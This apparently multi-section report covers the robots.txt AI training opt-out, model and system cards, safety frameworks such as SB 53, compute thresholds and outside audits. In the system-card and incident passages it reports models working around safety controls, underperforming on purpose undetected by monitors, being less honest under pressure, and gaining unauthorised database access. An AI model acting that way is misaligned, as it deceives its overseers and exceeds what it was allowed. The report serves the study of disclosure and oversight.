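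Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This opts the whole site out of training, except the press kit. The rule with the longest matching path applies, as it does for crawlers. Kelley writes in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* that the method "introduces no new directive names and no new grammar". That matters because Google's parser ignores lines it doesn't recognise, as Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. The working group's method adds a new type of line, so every crawler operator would have to update its software to read it. Existing parsers can already read the group of rules in Kelley's method and look up a path in it.

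The group has no effect on fetching. Suppose the owner's file also tells all crawlers to stay out of /drafts/:

| Page | May a crawler fetch it? | May the company train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| /news/today.html | Yes | No |
| /press-kit/logo.html | Yes | Yes |
| /drafts/plan.html | No | The crawler never gets it |

Rules under `User-agent: *` do not count as a training preference, however strict they are. Every robots.txt file that existed before the announcement therefore contains no training preference under the new scheme. This includes files whose owners had blocked AI crawlers by name for three years, although those blocks still apply to the named crawlers.

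The companies start at different times, and the opt-out does not cover the same uses at each. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, collected the dates:

| Company | Start | What the shared opt-out stops |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training Gemini, and grounding in Gemini Apps and in Vertex AI, its service for businesses |
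| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training |
| Anthropic | Has begun building support, no date | Training |

Google treats the shared opt-out as disallowing Google-Extended unless the file mentions Google-Extended separately. Because that name covers both training and grounding, a newspaper that refuses training is also removed from the sources that Gemini's apps can cite. Allowing Google-Extended reverses this but also permits training, and Sasson finds no setting in Google's documentation that separates training from grounding. Neither choice affects Google Search, where AI answers have their own setting.

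Microsoft has separate controls for AI training and search grounding, so a newspaper can refuse training and still let Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite its articles. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a third setting, which allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the service it sells to other companies. Site owners can also set preferences for a single page.

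Under Microsoft's approach, site owners who opted out early will have to do so again. They have used two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, to keep pages out of its AI products. These tags stop working for that purpose on 1 March 2027, and Microsoft will then treat any page without a new preference as available for grounding. Sasson points out that once Microsoft finds either new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on all of the site's pages, so an owner who converts one section in February would lose the protection on the rest.

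### A standard that nobody has approved

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, which receives more than a thousand a year. Cooper stresses that Kelley's draft has no formal standing and that the working group had not considered it when the companies announced their support. She thinks the token could still become the de facto standard, whatever the IETF decides, if the largest search and AI companies read it and site owners add it to their robots.txt files. QWERTY spread in much the same way, except that typewriter makers followed typists instead of leading them.

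Cooper also criticizes the companies for not offering site owners a simple way to allow search but refuse training. They could have done so, because the working group had mostly agreed on a definition of search by the time of the announcement, and Google and Microsoft together have almost the entire web search market. There is no shared token for search or for AI use, although the industry's attention has moved from training to what models look up when they answer. Google and Microsoft each have their own controls and terms for that use.

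The companies argue that a simple signal now is better than a complete vocabulary later. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says that owners previously had to keep separate rules for every provider, and calls the signal a voluntary effort that leaves OpenAI's existing controls in place. John Mueller of Google, in a post quoted in Schwartz's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (2026), argues that owners get the benefit of the IETF's definition of training while the group is still discussing the rest, and adds that the proposal is consistent with the EU Code. This is a fair argument on training, since owners asked for exactly this and the group had not delivered it in nearly two years. It explains less well why Google attached grounding to a token whose name mentions only training.

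Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' coalition on standards, told Digiday that backing Kelley's draft before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of the standards process. Springer also objected that the draft treats silence as permission. Strictly speaking, it treats silence as no preference, but the EU's exception for data mining applies unless the owner objects, so the result in Europe is much the same.

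Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, thinks the token is worth adding but called it "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to avoid data from third-party scrapers or Common Crawl. Site owners who want to keep pages out of Common Crawl's archive still have to name its crawler, CCBot. Meta has not committed to the token, though a spokesman said the company supports publishers' ability to express preferences.

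However, digitalmedusa warns in *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy* that owners who opt out under a broad definition may also block summaries, translations and assistants that people rely on. In that respect the token's narrowness is an advantage, at least at the companies that apply it only to training.

Owners will also find the new rule harder to check than the old one. A site's own logs record any request GPTBot makes for a forbidden page, which is how the Duke team could score the bot, but an owner has no record to check if a company fetches a page lawfully and then trains on it against the owner's wishes. Kelley's draft expires on 3 May 2027 unless he renews it or the working group adopts it, and by then Microsoft, and probably Google, will already be reading the token.

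## Model cards and system cards from 2018 to 2026: how AI developers came to report on their models

Only the company that develops an AI model can see most facts about it, such as whether it was trained on a particular web page or which tests it failed. Everyone else depends on disclosure formats, which are agreed forms for reporting these facts. The best-known format, the model card, began in 2018 as a page or two about fairness. It has since grown into system cards that can exceed 200 pages and deal mostly with dangerous abilities and misbehaviour.

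### A proposal about fairness

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, discovered that commercial face recognition software could not detect her face. She and other researchers showed that such software made far more errors on some groups than on others, and did especially badly with darker-skinned women. The software's documentation, where there was any, contained very little about such weaknesses.

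*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should publish a short record with it. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. The paper cited as precedents the data sheets that come with electronic components and the US Food and Drug Administration's 1998 requirement that drug trials report results by age, race and gender.

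"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance (such as skin type or lighting), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The results section has to break the figures down, first by single groups and then by combinations of groups. Suppose a face detector misses 29 faces out of 1,000, an error rate of 2.9%. If it misses nine of the 900 people with lighter skin and 20 of the 100 with darker skin, the error rates are 1% and 20%. If 50 of the people with darker skin are women and they account for 18 of the misses, their error rate is 36%. A card that gave only the overall 2.9% would be accurate but would hide these differences.

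Mitchell and colleagues expected some companies to publish cards because customers could then compare models. Each new card would make the others more useful, much as each new user makes a technology more attractive to others in Arthur's model of competing technologies. But this would happen only if developers ran the same tests, which Mitchell and colleagues did not require. They also allowed for secrecy, writing that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice".

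Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, displays each model's card on its page, which gave the format a very large user base. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a substantial gap between the public cards and the original proposal. *What's documented in AI* (2024) analysed 32,111 cards from Hugging Face. About three in four described how the model was trained, but developers more often left out the parts that might put a user off. Fewer than one in five cards had anything on evaluation or limitations, and about one in fifty covered environmental impact.

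The same team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate effect on downloads. Careful documentation may therefore benefit developers a little, though apparently not enough to persuade most of them to complete model cards.

### Why the cards grew

OpenAI published a "system card" for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. The new name fit because the product included filters and usage rules as well as a model, and these affected what users could do with it. The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 was 60 pages long. More than 50 outside experts had looked for ways to misuse GPT-4, and a nonprofit had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire money and computing power. A customer choosing a face detector needs to know whom it works for, but developers of a general-purpose chatbot also had to consider what a malicious user could do with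 it and what it might do by itself.

Anthropic called its 2023 report on Claude a "model card" but had switched to "system card" by early 2025. Google kept "model card" for its Gemini models. OpenAI now mostly uses "system card", although its *Deployment safety* page also lists a "model card" for a small program that recognises child sexual abuse images. No standards body has defined either term.

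Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A person choosing a model is unlikely to read that much. The readers are mostly researchers, journalists, rival developers and, increasingly, regulators.

### Two cards from the same week

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover much of the same ground in a different order:

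| Section | Anthropic | Starts on page | OpenAI | Starts on page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction and training data | 11 | Safety overview | 4 |
| 2 | Catastrophic risks under its safety framework | 14 | Training data | 6 |
| 3 | Cyberattack abilities and safeguards | 45 | Use inside the company | 7 |
| 4 | Harmful requests, child safety, bias | 59 | Harmful requests, users under 18 | 7 |
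| 5 | Safety when the model acts as an agent | 77 | Resistance to manipulation by users and web pages | 13 |
| 6 | Alignment | 90 | Health | 17 |
| 7 | Model welfare | 139 | Hallucinations | 19 |
| 8 | Capabilities | 166 | Alignment | 20 |
| 9 | Appendix | 206 | How easily monitors can catch misbehaviour | 43 |
| 10 | | | Catastrophic risks under its safety framework | 71 |

Alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers and users intend, takes up 49 pages of Anthropic's card. The test closest to Mitchell and colleagues' original purpose, a standard set of questions about social bias, takes up about three pages. The card also has 27 pages on the model's own welfare, a subject that has no section in OpenAI's card.

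The two companies' ratings are comparable in biology. Anthropic judged that its model had reached CB-1, its level for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI defines its "High" level in almost the same way.

The cybersecurity ratings are not comparable. OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", because with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In its summary, Anthropic describes its new model as its strongest yet at cyber tasks, but compares it only with other Claude models and gives no threshold, so readers cannot tell whether it would be Critical by OpenAI's definition. Both companies used ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. Anthropic reports it as a measure of ability, while OpenAI also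 planted a trap in the hardest problems to see whether Astra would exploit it.

The alignment figures have different units. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and found that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses). OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, and reports that Astra received about half as many serious flags as its previous model. Suppose, for illustration, that a long task takes 200 completions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of a problem. The chance of at least one problem in the task is then 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%, so the same behaviour would look about 200 times rarer if a company counted completions instead of tasks.

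Even one company's cards are hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards generally can't be compared directly with new ones, because it changes its tests, graders and policies. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, moved the assessment of catastrophic risks from the back of the document to the front.

### Candour and its limits

Both companies published unfavorable results. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and reported that the new model was less honest under pressure than other recent models. OpenAI reported that Astra had become harder to monitor. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without its monitors detecting it.

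OpenAI and Anthropic also correct their cards after publication. By 29 September, the change log for OpenAI's card had six entries. In one, OpenAI replaced health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, and in another it added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 had charts labeled with the wrong model's name, which the company fixed two days later.

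But the developer chooses the tests and decides what the results mean. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major card at length, argues that developers often interpret the results by impression. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its November model had not reached the higher biology threshold, CB-2, but complained that outsiders could not tell what score would have reached it. He disagreed outright with the company's decision on automated AI research. In his earlier commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*, he objected that OpenAI had drawn unjustified conclusions about the model's alignment from its results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI with stating plainly that its next model had reached "High" for AI self-improvement. These are one critic's readings, but he could make them only because the companies had published the evidence.

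The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, is a broader measure of disclosure. They check what each company discloses about its main model against 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering training data, labour, computing power, the model's abilities and risks, and its use after release. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, when companies could submit information directly. It fell to 40 across 13 companies in the December 2025 edition.

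Part of the fall came from the team adding harder indicators and scoring companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies already in the index also dropped sharply, including Meta, which went from 60 to 31. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people used their models. Long system cards add little information on these subjects. Anthropic, for example, describes its training data in a single paragraph, which mentions that its crawler follows robots.txt.

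### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card three weeks later. It called the first release experimental. Google had promised governments at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about how it assessed its models' risks. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing the company of breaking that promise.

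In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4 without one, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. xAI published a card about six weeks later. In 2026 OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that did not cover the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro.

None of these companies was penalized or had to withdraw a model. As with the developers of web robots in 1994, the pressure came mainly from peers, and it probably helped, since both Google and xAI published something. But a system card is most useful before people start relying on the model, and no gatekeeper checked for one at release the way a browser checks a certificate before loading a page.

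### The law adopts the format

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) said that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary but that a few jurisdictions were making some of them legal requirements. One of these was California, where SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

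The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most of these items, including an address for questions, were already in the first two sections of the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under their safety framework. All of this was common in system cards by 2025. The statute allows a developer to comply by putting the information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card".

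Signatories to the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice send the European Commission's AI Office a longer document called a Safety and Security Model Report. They publish at most a summary, and only where doing so would help to assess or reduce risks.

| What the developer reports | 2018 model card | System cards before the laws | California report | EU model report |
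|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Results by group of people | Yes | Briefly | No | No |
| Training data | If possible | Briefly | No | Yes |
| Tests for catastrophic risks | No | Yes | Summary, from large developers | Yes, in detail |
| Part played by outside testers | No | Often | Yes, from large developers | Yes, with any reports they wrote |
| Why the remaining risk is acceptable, and what would change that judgement | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |
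| Random samples of the model's answers in tests | No | No | No | Yes |
| Updates on a fixed schedule | No | No | No | At least every six months for a company's most capable models |

The new fields are all in the European report. The random samples may be the most useful, because a regulator can read the answers and form its own view of a test instead of relying on the developer's score. Neither document requires results broken down by group, which the model card was invented to report.

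Lawmakers removed requirements for detailed test disclosure and yearly independent audits from the bill before it passed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer could therefore cut a 200-page card to a few pages of summaries and still comply. It would have to keep some alignment results, because California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, but it could drop most of the benchmark scores and all of the welfare tests.

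SB 53 makes it harder to publish late or not at all. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is small for these companies but more than any penalty paid over Grok 4. The statute also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whereas websites that sent false P3P privacy codes faced no action in the United States. Companies may still be able to use some old excuses, such as arguing that an "experimental" release is for evaluation, which the law exempts, or that a "Pro" version is the same model with more reasoning time.

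Anthropic's card now refers to a separate compliance framework for the California law and the EU Code, and the company hires outside evaluators partly to meet that framework. Most of the card is still voluntary, but if Anthropic withdrew it, the company would now have to write a legally required report in its place.

### Labels on what models produce

Developers also attach information to individual AI outputs, mainly through signed records and watermarks. Under C2PA, a standard from a coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft, the company behind an image generator adds a record of the file's origin and signs it with a key that a certificate authority has vouched for. Any program that supports the standard can read the record, but a screenshot removes it. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, and usually only the company's own detector can find it. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday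 (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tested four watermarking systems on five outputs each, before and after ordinary edits such as paraphrasing or compression. For text and audio, the detectors recognised nine of ten originals but only one of 20 edited versions. For images and video, they recognised all ten originals and 19 of 20 edited versions. The samples are tiny, but the gap between the two groups is wide. OpenAI's text watermark, introduced in 2026, is on by default only in the EU, and outsiders must apply to use the detector. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. California moved the start of its own law to match. That law requires the largest providers to mark images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, and from 2027 large platforms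 will have to show users the origin data they find. Neither law specifies how much editing a mark must survive, so a provider can comply with a mark that disappears when someone edits the content.

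## Safety frameworks and compute thresholds from 2023 to 2026: from company policy to statute

A system card reports what a developer found when it tested a model, while a frontier safety framework sets out in advance what the developer will do about such findings. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, when no law required one. By late 2026 California, New York and Illinois had written frameworks into law, and the EU had built its rules for the most powerful models around them. Meanwhile, the companies kept rewriting their own frameworks and dropped some of their firmest commitments.

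### How a framework works

Anthropic named its document the Responsible Scaling Policy, following a proposal by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It had to set rules for risks that did not exist yet. The solution, as Anthropic (2026) describes it, was a set of "conditional, or if-then, commitments". Each has four parts:

| Part | Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|
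| Capability | Helping people to make such weapons |
| Threshold | The model would help someone with only a basic technical background significantly |
| Test | Quick tests of the model's knowledge, and a slower laboratory trial |
| Required safeguard | Filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model |

Anthropic switched these safeguards on in May 2025 without being sure that a model had crossed the threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. The laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available before it ended, and its results were still ambiguous.

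### From one company to Seoul

Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top" in which rivals copied the policy and governments later drew on it. Rivals followed fairly quickly. OpenAI (2023) released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks too. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

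*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then. The team worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

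Because those industries have had decades to develop their methods, the team also calculated a fairer target, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. That score was 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The best governance practices together scored 75%, while the median was 20%.

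Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe", which nobody can measure. Under many frameworks, the company would "consider" a step such as pausing development, but it was unclear who could order it. The scores rate what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less in practice.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, and 16 companies had signed by July 2024, when Apple joined. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

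The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some may guard their weights well without saying so, and others hardly develop models. The study therefore measures how far outsiders can verify the promises, not whether companies kept them. The White House had set up no way to check whether they did.

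### California turns the practice into a duty

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a wider AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed their report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication" of frameworks as an industry best practice. They add that some developers' reporting was not good enough and conclude that reporting must be mandatory.

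Before 2026, a company that ignored its safety framework risked only embarrassment. The law now requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework for up to $1 million per violation.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is considered large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

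| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | No | Yes, with a review every year |
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from its own internal use of models | No | Yes, normally every three months |
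| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, nor about following its framework |
| Largest fine in this law | None | $1 million per violation |

As the last row shows, the penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under that clause.

The law covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

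A framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its weights. But according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". The company still chooses what to test for, where to put the threshold and whether to release the model. Because vague promises are harder to break, this freedom gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague.

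The committee also listed the concessions legislators had made to reduce opposition. Besides dropping independent audits, they had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted changes. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* points out that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. The law required little change from those companies and put the same duties on competitors that had done less.

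### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on terms much closer to California's, with fines of up to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois has since enacted a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and considers mandatory transparency the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

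The EU regulates the content of safety frameworks more closely. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", and they can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice of July 2025. Signatories send their frameworks, which must meet the Code's criteria, to the European Commission's AI Office. The public may see only a summary. In California, frameworks are public apart from redactions, but no official decides whether they are good enough.

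The penalties also differ in size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What a company must report when something goes wrong

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

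The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Legislators narrowed several of these categories to cases with actual harm while the bill was in progress.

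In September 2026, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law had not applied to a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake. Under the statute's wording, a developer would not have to report that its model had broken into another company's database if nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion and the model had not deceived the developer. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that models have now gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

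Other rules are stricter about reporting. The EU's Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, whether or not anyone is injured. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

### One number from a revoked order

California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies that trained a model with more than that to report the model and their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the number was already in Wiener's vetoed bill, and it went from there into two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

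An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and reach 10²⁶ operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same chips reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in just under three days.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
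| Effect of crossing it | The law applies | The Act presumes a systemic risk, which the developer can dispute |
| A dangerous model below it | Not covered | The Commission can designate it |
| Who can change the number | The legislature | The Commission |

California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later modifications by the developer. A base model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations is below the 10²⁶ threshold. If the developer then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

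Few developers publish these totals, so outsiders have to estimate how many models exceed each threshold. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold. Far fewer were above California's at that time. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents to comply with the California law, so they evidently have models that it covers.

Training compute measures how much computation a developer used to build a model, but only roughly indicates what the model can do. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it, and legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks. The computation a model uses to produce answers after release does not count toward the threshold. Brookings mentions some observers who worry that companies will stop just short of it. OpenAI's Preparedness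 Framework goes by a model's capabilities rather than a legal compute threshold.

A compute threshold still has practical advantages. A company can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but it learns what the model can do only afterwards. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions each year and consider whether companies can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can verify who falls under them. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes. Legislators removed a clause that would have let the attorney general adjust the law's scope by regulation, so any change to the threshold requires a new act.

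### Companies rewrite their frameworks

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the trial version of its safety framework with the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version no longer tracked the risk that a model could persuade or manipulate people, which the company moved to its terms of service. OpenAI had previously undertaken not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that it would now release "high" risk models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. The change for "high" risk models is smaller than it sounds, since the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the update as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

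The clause about rivals matters more because, if every developer has one, the first company to release a dangerous model loosens the rules for all the others. Stelling's team noticed that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could weaken collectively.

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it admitted to having finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, a revision it called minor.

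The largest change came on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Version 3.0 drops that commitment and separates the safeguards Anthropic will apply whatever others do from those it only recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said it made the change because the thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had been slow to act, and a single company could not meet the highest requirements. As an example of such a requirement, it cited the research institute RAND, which considers the top level of protection against theft by the most capable states "currently not possible".

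GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and that the company argues a lone pause could leave it behind less careful companies. The policy also added regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models and a list of public, nonbinding safety goals. People who had relied on the promise to pause were still angry. The old policy did allow Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not match them, but many readers had taken the promise as unconditional. A pause puts the company that pauses at a disadvantage and benefits everyone else, and Anthropic had promised one before any other company agreed to do the same.

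There have been four revisions since. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, as the current one.

SB 53 did not prevent any of this. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need permission. The law also does not necessarily bind the policies that companies have published since 2023. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, and in May 2026 OpenAI published its own, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers what it calls "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

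OpenAI therefore now has an enforceable document and a more ambitious voluntary one, and it can change the second without changing the first. SB 53's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk probably covers both. The enforceable document is stronger in at least one respect, because it includes harmful manipulation, a risk the EU's Code requires signatories to address, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list a year earlier. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and doubts that testing before release is the best way to handle it.

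### A threshold that a company says it has met

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In April 2026 the company clarified that this means doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, which is harder to reach than doubling researchers' productivity. On 10 November it told investors, in an amended prospectus, that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in the system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, the company said it did not believe that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the card covered a single model, while the filing relied on the company's rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

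A few days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. An if-then rule works only if people can tell when its condition has been met, and within a week there were three slightly different answers on whether this threshold had been crossed, from Anthropic, its outside reviewer and its system card.

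### Washington in late 2026

States are still the main regulators of American AI developers. Brookings describes an executive order that would penalise states for regulating AI, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. But in November 2026, Singer and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with the questions California had taken up.

That month Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for legislation on the most advanced developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include letting the government block risky training and requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. A law would solve the problem the company had complained of, since competitors would have to stop too.

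California may act first. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that by early December the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator had proposed a bill that would set "speed limits" for AI development. Such limits would go well beyond SB 53, which lets a company train and release any model if it publishes its plans, follows them and reports on the results.

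## Outside testing and audit from 2023 to 2026: who checks AI developers

California's SB 53 requires a large AI developer to follow its own safety framework, but the developer usually judges its own compliance. Outsiders can check this in several ways, all of which people tend to call audits. In an outside test, an evaluator examines a model, for example by giving it hacking problems, and reports what it can do. In an audit against the company's own policy, an auditor reads records and interviews staff to see whether the company did what it promised. An audit against a common standard uses the same methods but holds the company to rules that also apply to its competitors.

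Suppose a company says in its framework that it will add filters to any model that scores above 60% on a biology test. Its new model scores 72%, and the company releases it without filters.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Outside test | The model scores 72% |
| Audit against the company's own policy | Fail |
| The same audit, after the company raises its limit to 80% | Pass |
| Audit against a common standard with a limit of 50% | Fail |

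SB 53 does not stop a company from raising its limit like this.

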